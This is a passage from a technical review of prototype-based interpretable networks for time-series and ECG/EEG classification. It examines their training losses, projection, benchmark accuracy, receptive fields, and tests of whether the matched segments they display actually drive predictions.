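The logarithm falls as the distance grows, so the maximum always comes from the closest segment. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, distances of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 give similarities of 9.21, 2.40, 0.69 and 0.10. As in ProSeNet, a distant prototype therefore contributes almost nothing.

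Each class score is a weighted sum of the similarities, with no constant term. Each prototype belongs to one class from the start. Its weights begin at 1 for that class and −0.5 for every other class, and training can change them.

### Training and projection

The encoder first trains for 50 epochs as part of an autoencoder, whose decoder Małkus and colleagues then discard. The prototypes and the $1\times1$ convolution then train for another 50 epochs while the rest of the encoder stays fixed. Four cycles follow, each consisting of joint training of the encoder and prototypes, projection, and retraining of the final layer.

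Apart from classification, the loss for joint training contains a cluster term and a separation term:

$$0.08\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\min_{j\in\mathcal P(y_i)}\min_t D^{(i)}_{j,t}\;-\;0.008\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\min_{j\notin\mathcal P(y_i)}\min_t D^{(i)}_{j,t},$$

where $\mathcal P(y_i)$ is the set of prototypes for the class of series $i$. The first part asks every series to contain at least one segment close to a prototype of its own class. The second asks all its segments to stay away from the prototypes of other classes. (The paper has a minus sign in both the separation term and its coefficient. Read literally, the two would cancel and reverse the effect, so the formula here follows the stated purpose.) A further penalty encourages small weights in the $1\times1$ convolution.

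This loss does not push prototypes of the same class apart. On the Libras hand-movement dataset, the two prototypes for some classes covered essentially the same fragment of the same recording.

Projection replaces each prototype with the closest encoded segment in the training data:

$$P_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{\tilde Z}\lVert\tilde Z-P_j\rVert^2 .$$

Projecting a prototype onto a training segment can change the similarity scores a great deal. Suppose a two-dimensional latent space has a learned prototype at (0.9, 0.2) and encoded training segments at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4). Both segments are at squared distance 0.05 from the prototype, so both have a similarity of 3.04 and the choice between them is arbitrary. If the prototype is projected onto (1, 0), that segment's similarity rises to 9.21 and the other's falls to 1.79.

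The classifier then needs refitting, as with the shapelet at 3 in the earlier example. ProtoTSNet retrains its final layer after every projection, with everything else fixed. During this retraining, a penalty on negative weights makes the network less likely to use the absence of one class's pattern as evidence for another.

### Which channels matter

The masks let Małkus and colleagues calculate a score for the importance of each channel. If $\delta_{im}$ is 1 when group $i$ receives channel $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from group $i$ to latent feature $j$, then

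$$I_m=\sum_j\Big|\sum_i\delta_{im}w_{ij}\Big| .$$

The score is easy to compute and correctly identified the irrelevant channel in the artificial series described earlier. But it leaves out the convolution filters, which determine how each group uses the channels it receives. The score may therefore attribute a group's output to a channel that the group has learned to ignore.

Channel importance can also be misleading when weights cancel. Suppose one group receives channels A and B, another receives B and C, and a single latent feature combines the groups with weights 1 and −1. Channels A and C then have an importance of 1, while B has an importance of 0. But B may still affect the latent feature, because the two groups apply different filters to it and their outputs need not cancel.

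Each channel also gets only one score for the entire model. Małkus and colleagues acknowledge that this score is the same for every prototype, so it can't show which ECG lead produced a particular match.

### Accuracy on 30 datasets

Małkus and colleagues compared ProtoTSNet with seven other methods on the original UEA archive. The table shows each method's average rank (1 is best) and the number of datasets on which it exceeded the available computing resources.

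| Method | Type of explanation | Average rank | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | none | 2.73 | 4 |
| LITEMVTime | heat map, computed afterwards | 3.03 | 1 |
| ProtoTSNet | prototypical parts | 3.90 | 0 |
| TapNet | none intended | 4.33 | 0 |
| Shapelet transform | shapelets | 4.43 | 5 |
| PETSC | frequent symbolic patterns | 5.30 | 5 |
| MTEX-CNN | heat map, computed afterwards | 5.73 | 0 |
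| XCM | heat map, computed afterwards | 6.00 | 0 |

They conclude that ProtoTSNet is the best of the three methods with built-in explanations, but this depends on their ranking unfinished runs last. On the 25 datasets where both ProtoTSNet and the shapelet method finished, the shapelet method was more accurate on 13, ProtoTSNet was more accurate on 11, and they tied on one. Average accuracy was 73.7% for the shapelet method and 72.1% for ProtoTSNet. It is fair to penalize a method for heavy computation, but the ranking then no longer measures accuracy alone. The same rule probably makes ROCKET's lead look smaller than it is. The shapelet method's explanations are also harder to follow than its name suggests, because it feeds its distances to a large collection of decision trees.

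ProtoTSNet's results vary a lot between datasets. On DuckDuckGeese it came first with 68.8%, ahead of ROCKET with 52.0%. But it trailed LITEMVTime on Handwriting (20.2% against 64.1%) and ROCKET on EigenWorms (38.9% against 90.8%).

An ablation compared the grouped encoder with an ordinary one, each with and without pretraining. The full design, the grouped encoder with pretraining, had the best average rank (1.90), followed by the ordinary encoder without pretraining (2.33). Their average accuracies were close, at 69.7% and 69.1%. The only statistically significant difference was between the full design and the grouped encoder without pretraining, which ranked last. All four versions also used settings tuned for the full design. The main reason to use the grouped encoder is therefore the channel scores rather than better accuracy.

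The ablation didn't include a version without prototypes, so it doesn't show whether they help or harm accuracy. Dau and colleagues recommend comparing accuracy with and without them.

### When the part is the whole

Cross-validation also chose the length of the prototypes, from about 1% of the series up to all of it. It chose the full length on 10 of the 30 datasets, including Epilepsy, Heartbeat and CharacterTrajectories, and half the length on another seven.

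A prototype as long as the series fits at only one position, so the maximum over positions has no effect and the network compares the two encodings step by step from beginning to end. The explanation is then that two whole recordings are similar, rather than two segments, and the entire input is shaded, which doesn't show where the pattern is. For a third of the archive, ProtoTSNet is therefore a whole-series prototype network like that of Gee and colleagues, except that it uses projection instead of a decoder.

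This doesn't prove that the patterns in those datasets are long, because cross-validation picked the most accurate length, however small its lead. In their sensitivity analysis, Małkus and colleagues found several lengths with comparable accuracy on CharacterTrajectories, one of the ten. Someone who cares about the explanation could choose the shortest length whose accuracy is, say, less than one percentage point below the best.

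Very short prototypes, by contrast, have hardly any shape for a reader to recognise. On DuckDuckGeese, where ProtoTSNet had its largest lead, the chosen length was 1% of 270 steps, or about three, and on RacketSports it was 10% of 30 steps, also three. Such short prototypes can still be useful to the network because each latent column also reflects the surrounding measurements.

### The price of "this resembles that"

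Małkus and colleagues used the Libras dataset to test how much accuracy depends on negative evidence. They used two prototypes for each of the 15 classes and increased the penalty on negative weights in the final layer.

| Penalty coefficient | Accuracy (%) | Negative weights between classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 88.3 | many |
| 0.003 | 85.6 | occasional |
| 0.01 | 85.2 | almost none |

At the highest setting, the network labels a gesture almost entirely by what it resembles, which is how most people would read the display. Accuracy falls by 3.1 percentage points, or between five and six of the 180 test series, and most of the drop comes with the first increase in the setting. This seems a modest loss for an explanation that most people would interpret correctly.

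However, the main experiments used the lowest setting, 0.001, with ten prototypes per class. If that setting behaves similarly elsewhere, the model that achieved the average rank of 3.90 often lowers a label's score when the input resembles other classes. A display of only the matches with the predicted class would omit part of the calculation.

### What a real recording does and doesn't settle

After projection, each prototype in the network is exactly the encoding of a training segment. That segment can be shown directly, without a decoder that might blur it or add an artificial kink. A cardiologist can look up the full recording, the patient's other results and the label, and may find that the label was wrong. This is about as close as a network that compares encodings can get to meeting condition 1.

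Copying a prototype from the training data still doesn't show which feature of the segment produced the match. The earlier toy encoder, which uses only the differences between neighbouring values, gives the training segments (0, 4, 0) and (3, 7, 3) identical encodings, so projection could select either. If it selects (3, 7, 3), the reader sees a tall peak on a raised baseline. A new recording with the segment (0, 2, 0) counts as an excellent match, although its peak is half as high and its baseline isn't raised. The displayed values are real, but the baseline doesn't affect the comparison and the height affects it very little.

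A segment copied from the training data keeps every detail, including sensor noise and the quirks of one patient, and all of these details look equally relevant. A decoded curve, by contrast, may average out features that the encoder discards.

Showing several matches side by side helps narrow down which features of a prototype affect the match. Małkus and colleagues plotted the four best-matching test series for two Libras prototypes, one a single arch and the other a short zigzag. If the matches differ in size or speed, the network evidently matches series despite those differences. A feature that all the matches share may affect the match, but it may also just be common in that class and have no effect on the encoder's output.

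### ProtoECGNet: 71 diagnoses

Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoECGNet*, applied projected prototypes to full clinical ECGs, which have 12 channels and often more than one diagnosis. Their data come from PTB-XL, which Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) describe in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*. It contains 21,837 ten-second recordings from 18,885 patients, annotated by up to two cardiologists. (Sethi and colleagues give slightly lower totals, 21,799 and 18,869.)

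Two physicians sorted the 71 labels by what a doctor has to look at, and each group has its own network:

- The rhythm branch covers 16 labels. It averages its encoding over time and compares the whole recording with whole-recording prototypes.
- The morphology branch covers 52 labels that depend on the shape of individual waves. Its prototypes are local and span about 0.94 seconds.
- The global branch covers three labels, including electrolyte disturbances, that affect all channels throughout the recording.

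A final classifier combines all the match scores. Grouping the diagnoses is a more principled way to choose prototype length than cross-validation, because it specifies in advance which diagnoses should have a local explanation. Sethi and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the grouping can't represent conditions that affect both rhythm and shape.

In the morphology branch, the encoded recording has 32 time steps and a prototype covers three, so there are 30 possible positions. The network measures cosine similarity at each position and averages the five highest values. A recording whose five highest similarities are all 0.6 therefore scores higher than one with a 0.9 and four 0.5s, although the second contains the best single match. Averaging makes sense for a recording with about ten beats, but a display that highlights only one window shows only part of what determined the score.

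Recordings with multiple diagnoses also require a different loss. The cluster term lets a prototype attract any recording that has its diagnosis, even if the patient has others. A new contrastive term compares the prototypes with each other, and rewards similarity more when their diagnoses overlap more in the training data. The overlap is the number of recordings with both diagnoses divided by the number with at least one. For example, if 30 recordings have both and 100 have at least one, the overlap is 0.3.

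Sethi and colleagues measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a random recording with a diagnosis scores higher than a random one without it. Their model averaged 0.913 over the 71 labels, compared with 0.925 for an ordinary network and 0.886 for their model without the contrastive term. A single network with local prototypes for all 71 labels reached 0.909, so the three branches added little by this measure. Their advantage over the best single network grows to 0.015 when common diagnoses count for more in the average.

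Using prototypes seems to reduce performance mainly on rhythm. The rhythm branch scored 0.906 on its 16 labels, while an ordinary network scored 0.940. The morphology branch scored 0.905, higher than its ordinary counterpart's 0.887.

Projection links a prototype to a training segment but does not identify which features of that segment produce a match. In an example from Sethi and colleagues, the network detects a heart attack affecting the front of the heart, and the display highlights 0.9 seconds of the patient's ECG beside 0.9 seconds of a training ECG with the same diagnosis. They write that the model "appears to have identified a match" based on raised ST segments (the part of the trace after each main spike) in the leads over the front of the chest. A cardiologist would hope for a match on this basis, but this explanation is an interpretation of the picture, not an output of the network.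 The highlighted window contains 12 channels with about 94 measurements each, and the first filter already combines all 12 channels.

The contrastive term in the loss keeps the prototypes of diagnoses that occur together close to each other, so a strong match may reflect a feature common to several diagnoses instead of the one that distinguishes them. Abnormal Q waves, for example, occur in several kinds of heart attack. Two physicians rated the prototypes as clear and representative, but they did not judge the matches between prototypes and input ECGs.

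### ProtoEEG-kNN: a similarity for every channel

Keeping the channels apart until the end can make a match more specific. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) does this for electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of electrical activity in the brain). Its network, ProtoEEG-kNN, detects short discharges that occur between epileptic seizures. Neurologists consider both the shape of a discharge and its location on the scalp.

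The data are 16,499 one-second EEGs with 37 channels, and no patient appears in both the training and test sets. Eight specialists voted on whether each sample showed a discharge, and they disagreed on about 81% of the samples. Each label is therefore the proportion of specialists who saw one.

The encoder processes each channel separately. For channel $c$, the similarity $s_c$ between two EEGs is a weighted average of four comparisons: the latent vectors, the range of the signal, its variance, and the strength of its frequencies. The total is

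$$s=\sum_c w_c\,s_c,$$

where $w_c$ indicates how important the channel is in the new EEG. To find $w_c$, the program sets all the other channels to zero and asks SpikeNet, an existing discharge detector, how likely a discharge is. It then rescales the 37 answers so that they add up to 1.

A display can therefore show exactly how much each channel added to the match, and how much of that came from range, variance or frequency. This improves on a single distance between encodings, although the latent part of the similarity is as hard to interpret as before. The weights can also be misleading when there is no discharge. With two channels, detector outputs of 0.02 and 0.01 produce the same weights as 0.8 and 0.4, so the map can highlight a channel in which the detector found almost nothing.

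Tang and colleagues first train a network with learned prototypes to shape the latent space, then replace those prototypes with all 12,411 training EEGs. The prediction is the average label of the ten most similar EEGs. If seven have the label 1 and three have 0.5, the prediction is 0.85. Projection is unnecessary, and condition 4 holds exactly for the ten neighbours together, because nothing else enters the prediction.

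Accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 80.2% for the version with learned prototypes and 77.1% for SpikeNet. The predictions also followed the specialists' votes more closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.53 against 0.21 and 0.43. Removing both the channel weights and the three statistical comparisons, which help explain the predictions, had little effect on performance. Accuracy was 81.1% without them, and the AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.885.

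Five experts then ranked four possible matches for each of 100 test EEGs, without knowing where the matches came from. They ranked ProtoEEG-kNN's match first 47% of the time, an older nearest-neighbour method's match 37%, a random EEG with the same label 10%, and the match from the ProtoPNet-style network, which uses learned prototypes, 5%. That network was almost as accurate as the final one, yet experts preferred a random example of the class to the prototype it selected. This may be partly because a small set of prototypes contains fewer close look-alikes than 12,411 recordings do. Even so, the result is strong evidence that projection alone doesn't satisfy condition 3.

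### ProtoSSL: prototypes before labels

All these networks need labelled data to learn their prototypes. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) instead learns them from unlabelled ECGs and attaches the labels later.

The network encodes each one-second window of a recording separately and compares it with 1,000 prototypes. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, which gives a list of 1,000 similarities per recording. A small extra network transforms these lists, and the training loss is lower when the transformed lists are more alike for two ECGs from the same patient than for ECGs from different patients. Another loss term spreads the prototypes out. Two ECGs from one patient are likely to share diagnoses, but also body build and perhaps details of electrode placement, so some prototypes may capture build or placement instead of disease.

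For a new task, the program scores how well each prototype separates recordings with a label from those without it. The score is the prototype's average similarity to recordings with the label minus its average similarity to the others, divided by a pooled standard deviation. A standard assignment algorithm then gives each label 14 prototypes, maximizing the total score without using any prototype twice. PTB-XL has 71 labels, so the algorithm must use $71\times14=994$ of the 1,000 prototypes and can leave out only six, however poorly the others fit.

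Each assigned prototype then moves to the most similar window from a training recording that has the same label, and a logistic regression learns the final weights. The encoder and prototypes can first be trained further on the labelled data. The table shows the average AUROC on six ECG datasets.

| Dataset | Labels | Pretrained, then trained further | Pretrained, unchanged | Trained from scratch with labels |
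|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext | 12 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.805 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 46 | 0.813 | 0.806 | 0.805 |
| ZZU pECG (children) | 4 | 0.815 | 0.776 | 0.790 |
| PTB-XL | 71 | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| CinC Georgia | 50 | 0.883 | 0.845 | 0.862 |
| CODE-15% | 7 | 0.966 | 0.949 | 0.962 |

With further training, the pretrained prototypes did best on all six. Left unchanged, they outperformed a network trained from scratch in only two cases, one of them barely. Their advantage is clearer when labels are scarce. On EchoNext and MIMIC-IV-ECG, ProtoSSL with further training on about 4,000 labelled recordings matched prototypes pretrained *with* labels and then trained on more than 64,000.

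Song and colleagues also compared a model using the unchanged prototypes with the same kind of encoder without a prototype layer. The prototype model was less accurate on four of the six datasets. On EchoNext, raising the number of prototypes per label from 14 to 83 closed the accuracy gap when there were at least 8,000 training recordings, but gave the reader nearly 1,000 examples to consider.

Restricting projection to recordings with the right label guarantees that a prototype for premature ventricular contractions (early extra beats) comes from a patient who had them. But the label applies to the whole ten-second recording, and the prototype is only one second long. A recording with a single early beat has 19 overlapping windows, most of which show ordinary beats, and projection could copy any of them. Only training makes it likely that the copied window contains the early beat.

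## How much of the series a matched segment depends on

ProtoSSL cuts an ECG into one-second windows before encoding it, so each encoded window depends on one second of the recording. ProtoTSNet encodes the whole recording first and then compares prototypes with segments of the encoded series. A segment 20 positions long can depend on far more than 20 measurements, in which case a display that shades only 20 violates condition 2. For a convolutional encoder, simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on how many measurements a segment can depend on.

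### Counting the input steps

A convolution filter with kernel size $k$ reads $k$ positions of the layer below. With a dilation of $d$, those positions are $d$ apart. With a stride of $s$, the filter moves $s$ positions at a time, which shortens the output by a factor of roughly $s$.

Let $R_\ell$ be the length of the stretch of input that can influence one position in layer $\ell$, and let $J_\ell$ be the number of input steps between neighbouring positions in that layer. For the raw series, both are 1. The first and last positions that a filter reads are $(k_\ell-1)d_\ell$ positions apart in the layer below, or $(k_\ell-1)d_\ell J_{\ell-1}$ input steps. Each of them already depends on $R_{\ell-1}$ steps, so

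$$R_\ell=R_{\ell-1}+(k_\ell-1)\,d_\ell\,J_{\ell-1},\qquad J_\ell=s_\ell\,J_{\ell-1}.$$

The value for the last layer, $R$, is the encoder's receptive field. A prototype of length $L$ covers $L$ neighbouring positions and therefore depends on $R+(L-1)J$ input steps. If every stride is 1, this is $L+R-1$.

Three layers with kernel size 7, stride 1 and dilations of 1, 2 and 4 have a receptive field of $R=1+6+12+24=43$ steps, so a prototype of length 20 depends on $20+43-1=62$ steps. Highlighting only 20 of them leaves out 42, or 21 on each side. The number left out is always $R-1$, regardless of prototype length, so it matters most for short prototypes.

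The AtrialFibrillation recordings have 128 measurements a second, so 20 steps last 0.16 seconds, enough to cover the main spike of a heartbeat. The 21 hidden steps before it cover another 0.16 seconds, where the P-wave appears in a normal beat but not in atrial fibrillation. The network could therefore respond to the missing P-wave while the display shades a normal spike, and a cardiologist would reasonably conclude that the match makes no sense.

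Strides make the receptive field grow faster because each later layer takes bigger steps through the input. ProtoECGNet's morphology branch turns ten seconds of ECG, or 1,000 samples per channel, into 32 positions, so neighbouring positions are about 32 samples apart. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, has the same total stride, and the formula gives it a receptive field of 435. In a one-dimensional version of ResNet-18, a prototype of three positions would depend on $435+2\times32=499$ samples. That is about five seconds, or half the recording, whereas the highlighted segment is 0.94 seconds long.

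The formula also leaves out some operations that use the entire series. Z-normalising the whole recording beforehand, or using a layer that normalises each recording by its own mean over time, makes every position depend on every measurement. Batch normalisation, which is more common, usually uses fixed averages from training once the network is in use, so it doesn't widen the receptive field.

### What this means for ProtoTSNet

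ProtoTSNet's encoded series has as many positions as the input, so the formula $L+R-1$ applies. The network combines small Conv1D encoders with a $1\times1$ convolution, which doesn't increase $R$ because its kernel size is 1. Małkus and colleagues state that mapping a prototype back to the input requires taking the receptive field into account. How much wider the mapped segment should be depends on the kernel sizes and dilations.

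The table combines prototype lengths selected by cross-validation for ProtoTSNet, rounded to whole steps, with two illustrative receptive fields that are not ProtoTSNet's own. The first, 43, comes from the example above. The second, 14, follows from the default kernel sizes of 8, 5 and 3 in aeon's *TapNetNetwork*, a Python implementation of TapNet, if the stride is 1.

| Dataset | Prototype length $L$ | Input steps if $R=14$ | Input steps if $R=43$ |
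|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGeese | 3 | 16 | 45 |
| PhonemeSpectra | 22 | 35 | 64 |
| Cricket | 120 | 133 | 162 |
| EigenWorms | 180 | 193 | 222 |

On Cricket and EigenWorms, shading only the prototype's length would leave out a fairly small share of the steps that can affect the match, with either encoder. On DuckDuckGeese, it would leave out at least four-fifths of them, even with the smaller receptive field. On the ten datasets where the prototype is as long as the series, the shading covers every step.

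One of ProtoTSNet's artificial-series prototypes includes an uninformative stretch, which Małkus and colleagues attribute to partial overlap with the informative first 40 steps. The wide receptive field suggests another explanation. With $R=43$, a position can depend on measurements up to 21 steps away, so even a prototype that started at step 61 would receive information from step 40. The shading could then lie entirely in the uninformative part, although the match depended on the informative one.

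To keep the encoded series as long as the input, an encoder has to add artificial values, usually zeros, at both ends of the recording. With $R=43$, the first encoded position depends on 22 real measurements and 21 added values. The same beat can therefore be encoded differently at the edge of a recording than in the middle. In the Libras recordings, which have 45 steps, only three positions would depend entirely on real measurements.

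### Steps that can matter and steps that do

The receptive field is an upper bound on how much of the series a matched segment depends on, because some measurements inside it may have almost no influence. The *effective* receptive field describes how that influence is distributed. Even when all the weights are equal, central measurements have more influence than those at the edges because more paths connect them to the output.

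In the three-layer example, each output position has $7\times7\times7=343$ routes back to the input. The outermost input steps have one route each, while the centre step has 11 and its neighbours have 14 each. The middle 21 of the 43 steps account for 71% of the routes. If all the weights were equal and the layers were linear, each step's influence on the output would be proportional to its number of routes.

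For the prototype of length 20, 62% of the routes, counted over all its positions, are in the 20 highlighted steps, and 38% are in the 42 steps that are not highlighted. Highlighting the centre is therefore a better approximation than the raw count of 20 out of 62 steps suggests, but it still omits more than a third of the influence.

Training can also move the influence away from the centre. If every filter learned to copy the first of its seven inputs and give zero weight to the rest, the three layers would shift the series by 3, 6 and 12 steps, and each encoded position would be a copy of the measurement 21 steps earlier. A prototype of length 20 would then depend on 20 measurements, all outside the shaded segment. A trained network is unlikely to do exactly this, but the architecture allows it.

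One way to estimate the effective field is to differentiate the match score with respect to each measurement and average the absolute values over many recordings. This measures only the response to small changes. If a unit has levelled off, as tanh does for large inputs, the derivative may be close to zero even though removing a whole wave would change the score considerably. Averaging can also hide an unusual recording in which a distant artefact dominates. The theoretical field often includes measurements that have little effect on the score, but it is valid for every recording.

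### Encoders with no limit

In a recurrent encoder, the state at step 500 can depend on all of the first 500 measurements. If a second pass runs backwards through the series, every position can depend on the whole recording. This influence may fade with distance. In a simple linear case where each step keeps a fraction 0.9 of the previous state, a measurement 43 steps back retains about 1% of its original influence, but with a fraction of 0.99 it retains 65%. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks were designed to preserve information over many steps, which helps classification but makes it harder to justify highlighting only a short segment as the basis for a match.

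*ProtoPLSTM*, a fall-detection network, combines convolutions with a recurrent layer. According to the comparison in *ProtoPGTN* (2025), *ProtoPLSTM* has four convolutional layers with kernel size 5 and stride 2. The receptive field before the recurrent layer is therefore $1+4(1+2+4+8)=61$ steps. A recording of 144 steps becomes six positions, each covering more than 40% of the input. The recurrent layer then passes information between these positions, so its outputs can depend on more than 61 steps.

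With self-attention, a single layer is enough to make each output depend on the whole series. Each output is a weighted average over all positions, and the softmax makes every weight positive. Suppose a recording has 100 steps with equal attention scores, so each has a weight of 0.01. If an artefact raises the score of one step far from the highlighted beat by 5, that step's weight becomes 0.60 and every other weight falls to 0.004. The highlighted beat then contributes less than half as much as before, although none of its measurements changed.

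The network in *ProtoPGTN* goes further, because its comparison isn't tied to any position in time. One transformer relates the time steps to each other, and another relates the channels. A gate weights the two outputs, and a linear layer compresses them into one vector of 128 numbers for the whole recording. Each prototype is also a vector of 128 numbers, which the network compares with the recording's vector by cosine similarity. The stated reason for this design is to save training time by not sliding every prototype along the encoded series.

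The paper nevertheless calls its prototypes "representative subsequences" and displays them as short windows. Its example comes from ArticularyWordRecognition, a dataset of mouth movements recorded by sensors during speech. Each recording has nine channels and 144 steps. Prototype 62 appears as steps 30 to 59 of channel 5 in one training recording. That window contains 30 of the recording's 1,296 measurements, or 2.3%.

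For a test recording of class 0, the display puts a red box around the part of a channel that is most similar to the prototype. The scores beside the box are about 0.95 to 0.97 for three prototypes of the correct class and about 0.10 for three of another class. Regardless of how the box is placed, these scores measure the similarity between entire recordings, not the similarity of the boxed segment, so a change in any of the other eight channels could alter them. An accurate display of this comparison would show both complete recordings, with nine channels each.

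During training, a mask stops each time step from attending to later ones, and the network switches this mask off for new recordings. Every five epochs, projection replaces each prototype with the encoding of a training recording. If the mask is on during projection, encoding the same recording later with the mask off could produce a different vector, and the recording would then match its own prototype imperfectly.

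### Evidence from photographs

A 2024 benchmark by Sacha and colleagues tested this problem in image networks with prototypical parts. It altered photographs outside the region the network highlights, and the match changed even though the highlighted region stayed the same. Photographs are a demanding case because their encoders are usually deep. ResNet-18's 435-pixel receptive field is wider than the standard 224-pixel input, so any pixel can in principle affect almost any position in the feature map.

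The benchmark confirms that the hidden part of the receptive field can matter in practice. It doesn't show how much that part matters in a time-series network, where the encoder may have three layers instead of eighteen.

The same experiment is easy to set up for an ECG. The tester keeps the 20 highlighted steps, replaces the 42 hidden ones with the corresponding stretch of another recording, and scores the match again at the same position. Smoothing the joins on the hidden side prevents an artificial jump from affecting the score. A second run replaces only measurements outside the full 62 steps, so the score must stay exactly the same. If it changes, some operation in the network uses more of the series than was calculated. These runs test only the match; the deletion tests in the next section check whether the label depends on it.

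### Keeping the match local

Encoding each window separately is the most reliable remedy. Nothing outside the window then enters the calculation, so condition 2 holds even with a transformer, as long as no earlier step rescales the window using the whole recording. Shapelets have this property too.

The main drawback is that a window can't represent a rhythm longer than itself. In ProtoSSL, a heart that pauses for three seconds and one that pauses for five both produce a one-second window without a beat. The network keeps only the highest similarity to each prototype, not the number of windows that match, so the two recordings can produce almost the same list of similarities. The list still contains some information about rhythm, because a recording might match one prototype with closely spaced beats and another with widely spaced ones. But it doesn't record the order of those intervals,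 and an interval longer than a second doesn't fit in any window.

Window boundaries cause a smaller loss. The 19 windows in a ten-second ECG start half a second apart, so every pattern of up to half a second fits entirely within at least one window. A pattern that lasts 0.8 seconds fits for only 40% of its possible starting times. Starting a window at every sample would solve this, but a ten-second recording at 100 samples a second would then have 901 windows, and the encoder would have to process about 90 times as many values as in a single pass.

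Song and colleagues let ProtoSSL's prototypes use either local encodings or one encoding of the whole input. Whole-input prototypes could capture the rhythm, but their explanations would no longer point to a particular second. ProtoECGNet makes essentially this choice separately for each group of diagnoses.

A shallow encoder is a compromise that still processes the recording in one pass. Two layers with kernel size 3 and stride 1 have a receptive field of 5, so a prototype of length 20 depends on 24 steps, only four more than the display shows. Extra $1\times1$ layers can make the encoding more complex without widening the receptive field. The prototype can still represent long patterns because it compares its positions in order, but a small receptive field gives the encoder less context for learning that a slow wave and a fast one are equivalent.

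It is uncertain how much a narrow field reduces accuracy. *ProtoPGTN* includes ProtoPConv, a version of ProtoPLSTM with three convolutional layers and no recurrent part, and reports that it scored more than 20 percentage points below ProtoPGTN on the univariate datasets. But the full ProtoPLSTM, whose recurrent layer removes the limit on the field, also scored poorly, averaging 62.8% compared with 76.5% for a simple network of fully connected layers. The original ProtoPLSTM code was written for a single dataset, and the researchers had to adapt it for the others. Much of ProtoPConv's deficit may come from this adaptation or from the design it shares with ProtoPLSTM.

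The simplest remedy is to shade the full receptive field, which requires no retraining and doesn't affect accuracy. In the three-layer example, the display could shade the 20 central steps darkly and the 42 around them lightly. This leaves unshaded every step that can't affect the match, though some of the shaded steps may have little effect on it. Shading works well when the field is short relative to the recording. On the 45-step Libras recordings, the same field would cover at least 41 steps wherever the match fell, so the shading would rule out at most four.

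## Tests of whether the model relies on the pattern shown

Even if the shading covers every step that can affect a match, the label may depend on something else. Condition 4 concerns the network's behaviour, so testing it requires running the network on data with a known cause, adding up what each match contributes, or altering the recording. Expert ratings, the most common evidence for medical prototypes, don't test it.

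### Data with a known cause

In the artificial series of Małkus and colleagues, sawtooth and rectangular patterns in two of the three channels mark one of four classes. These patterns appear only in the first 40 of the 100 steps. ProtoTSNet labelled every test series correctly.

Nothing after step 40 is related to the class, so the network must have used the first 40 steps, but the experiment doesn't show which ones. One edge of a rectangle might be enough to separate two classes, in which case a prototype covering only that edge would be a better explanation than one covering the whole rectangle.

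Małkus and colleagues report that all four prototypes captured informative steps, including the one that extends well into the uninformative part. Each prototype is 20 steps long, so it can fit at 81 positions in a series of 100 steps, and 40 of these overlap the informative part by at least one step. Four windows placed at random would therefore all overlap it about 6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but one run with four prototypes is weak evidence. It would be more convincing to measure the share of each prototype that lies in the informative part and average it over many runs.

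The test is also easy because the patterns always occur in the same 40 steps. A harder version would place them at a random position in each series and add a decoy, a conspicuous shape that occurs equally often in every class. Even then, success would show only that the method can find a known cause, and the same architecture trained on ECGs may still rely on something other than the pattern shown.

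### Which prototypes the network uses

For real data, Małkus and colleagues use *correct-class prototype usage* (CCPU), the share of a class's test series whose strongest match is a prototype of that class. On Libras, CCPU was 8% for the class mentioned earlier, 40% for another, and between 75% and 100% for the other 13.

The mean over the classes is 81%, below the network's accuracy of 85.6%. The classes are equal in size, so the network must have correctly labelled at least 4% of the test series, about eight of 180, even though their strongest match belonged to another class. This need not be a fault, because Małkus and colleagues found that some prototypes acquire positive weights for classes other than their own, so the network may use them as evidence for several classes.

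A high CCPU doesn't establish reliance either, because the score ignores the weights in the final layer. What counts is each prototype's similarity multiplied by its weight. ProtoTSNet's final layer has no constant term, so these products account for the entire lead of one class over another. Here is an invented example with three prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for the predicted class minus weight for the runner-up | Contribution to the lead |
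|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The predicted class leads by 3.0. Prototype A is the strongest match but contributes only 0.4, so showing A alone would leave out most of what decided the label. This calculation works for any network with a linear final layer and requires no extra experiments.

The calculation starts from the similarities, though, so it can show that the label depended on the match with prototype B, but not what in the recording produced that match.

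### Deleting a segment, or keeping only that segment

The direct way to test whether the network relies on the matched segment is to change the recording and run the network again. If the class score drops when the tester replaces the segment, the segment probably contributed to the score. If the tester instead replaces everything else and the label stays the same, the segment was probably enough by itself to produce that label.

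These two tests can disagree. Suppose a ten-second ECG contains ten beats with the same abnormal shape, and the network needs to find only one. Replacing the best-matching beat does not change the output, even though the network relies entirely on that shape. Replacing all ten would reveal the reliance. A test can also suggest reliance where there is none, because a network may give the same label to almost any unfamiliar input. The tester should therefore check which label the network gives when the whole recording has been replaced.

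The replacement values also affect the result. For example, the stretch (5, 5, 7, 5, 5) has a peak of height 2 on a baseline of 5. Setting the middle three values to zero gives (5, 0, 0, 0, 5), which has a jump of 5 at each edge of the gap. A filter that responds to sudden changes will react more strongly to this gap than it did to the peak.

Filling the gap with the recording's mean usually makes the jumps at its edges smaller, but a flat stretch where a beat should be looks like a pause in the heart's rhythm, which is itself a medical finding. Random noise can look like muscle tremor or the irregular waves of atrial fibrillation. In all these cases, the score may change because of what the tester added rather than what the tester removed. With INSHAPE's gates, zeros are not a new kind of input, because the predictor trains on series that contain them, but the gates can encode the label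 in the pattern of zeros.

A straight line between the segment's two ends avoids the jumps, but in the example it gives (5, 5, 5, 5, 5), which still has no beat. A real segment from another recording is better if the tester aligns it with the same phase of the heartbeat and adjusts its ends to the surrounding signal. It makes sense to average over several donor recordings, because each has its own peculiarities.

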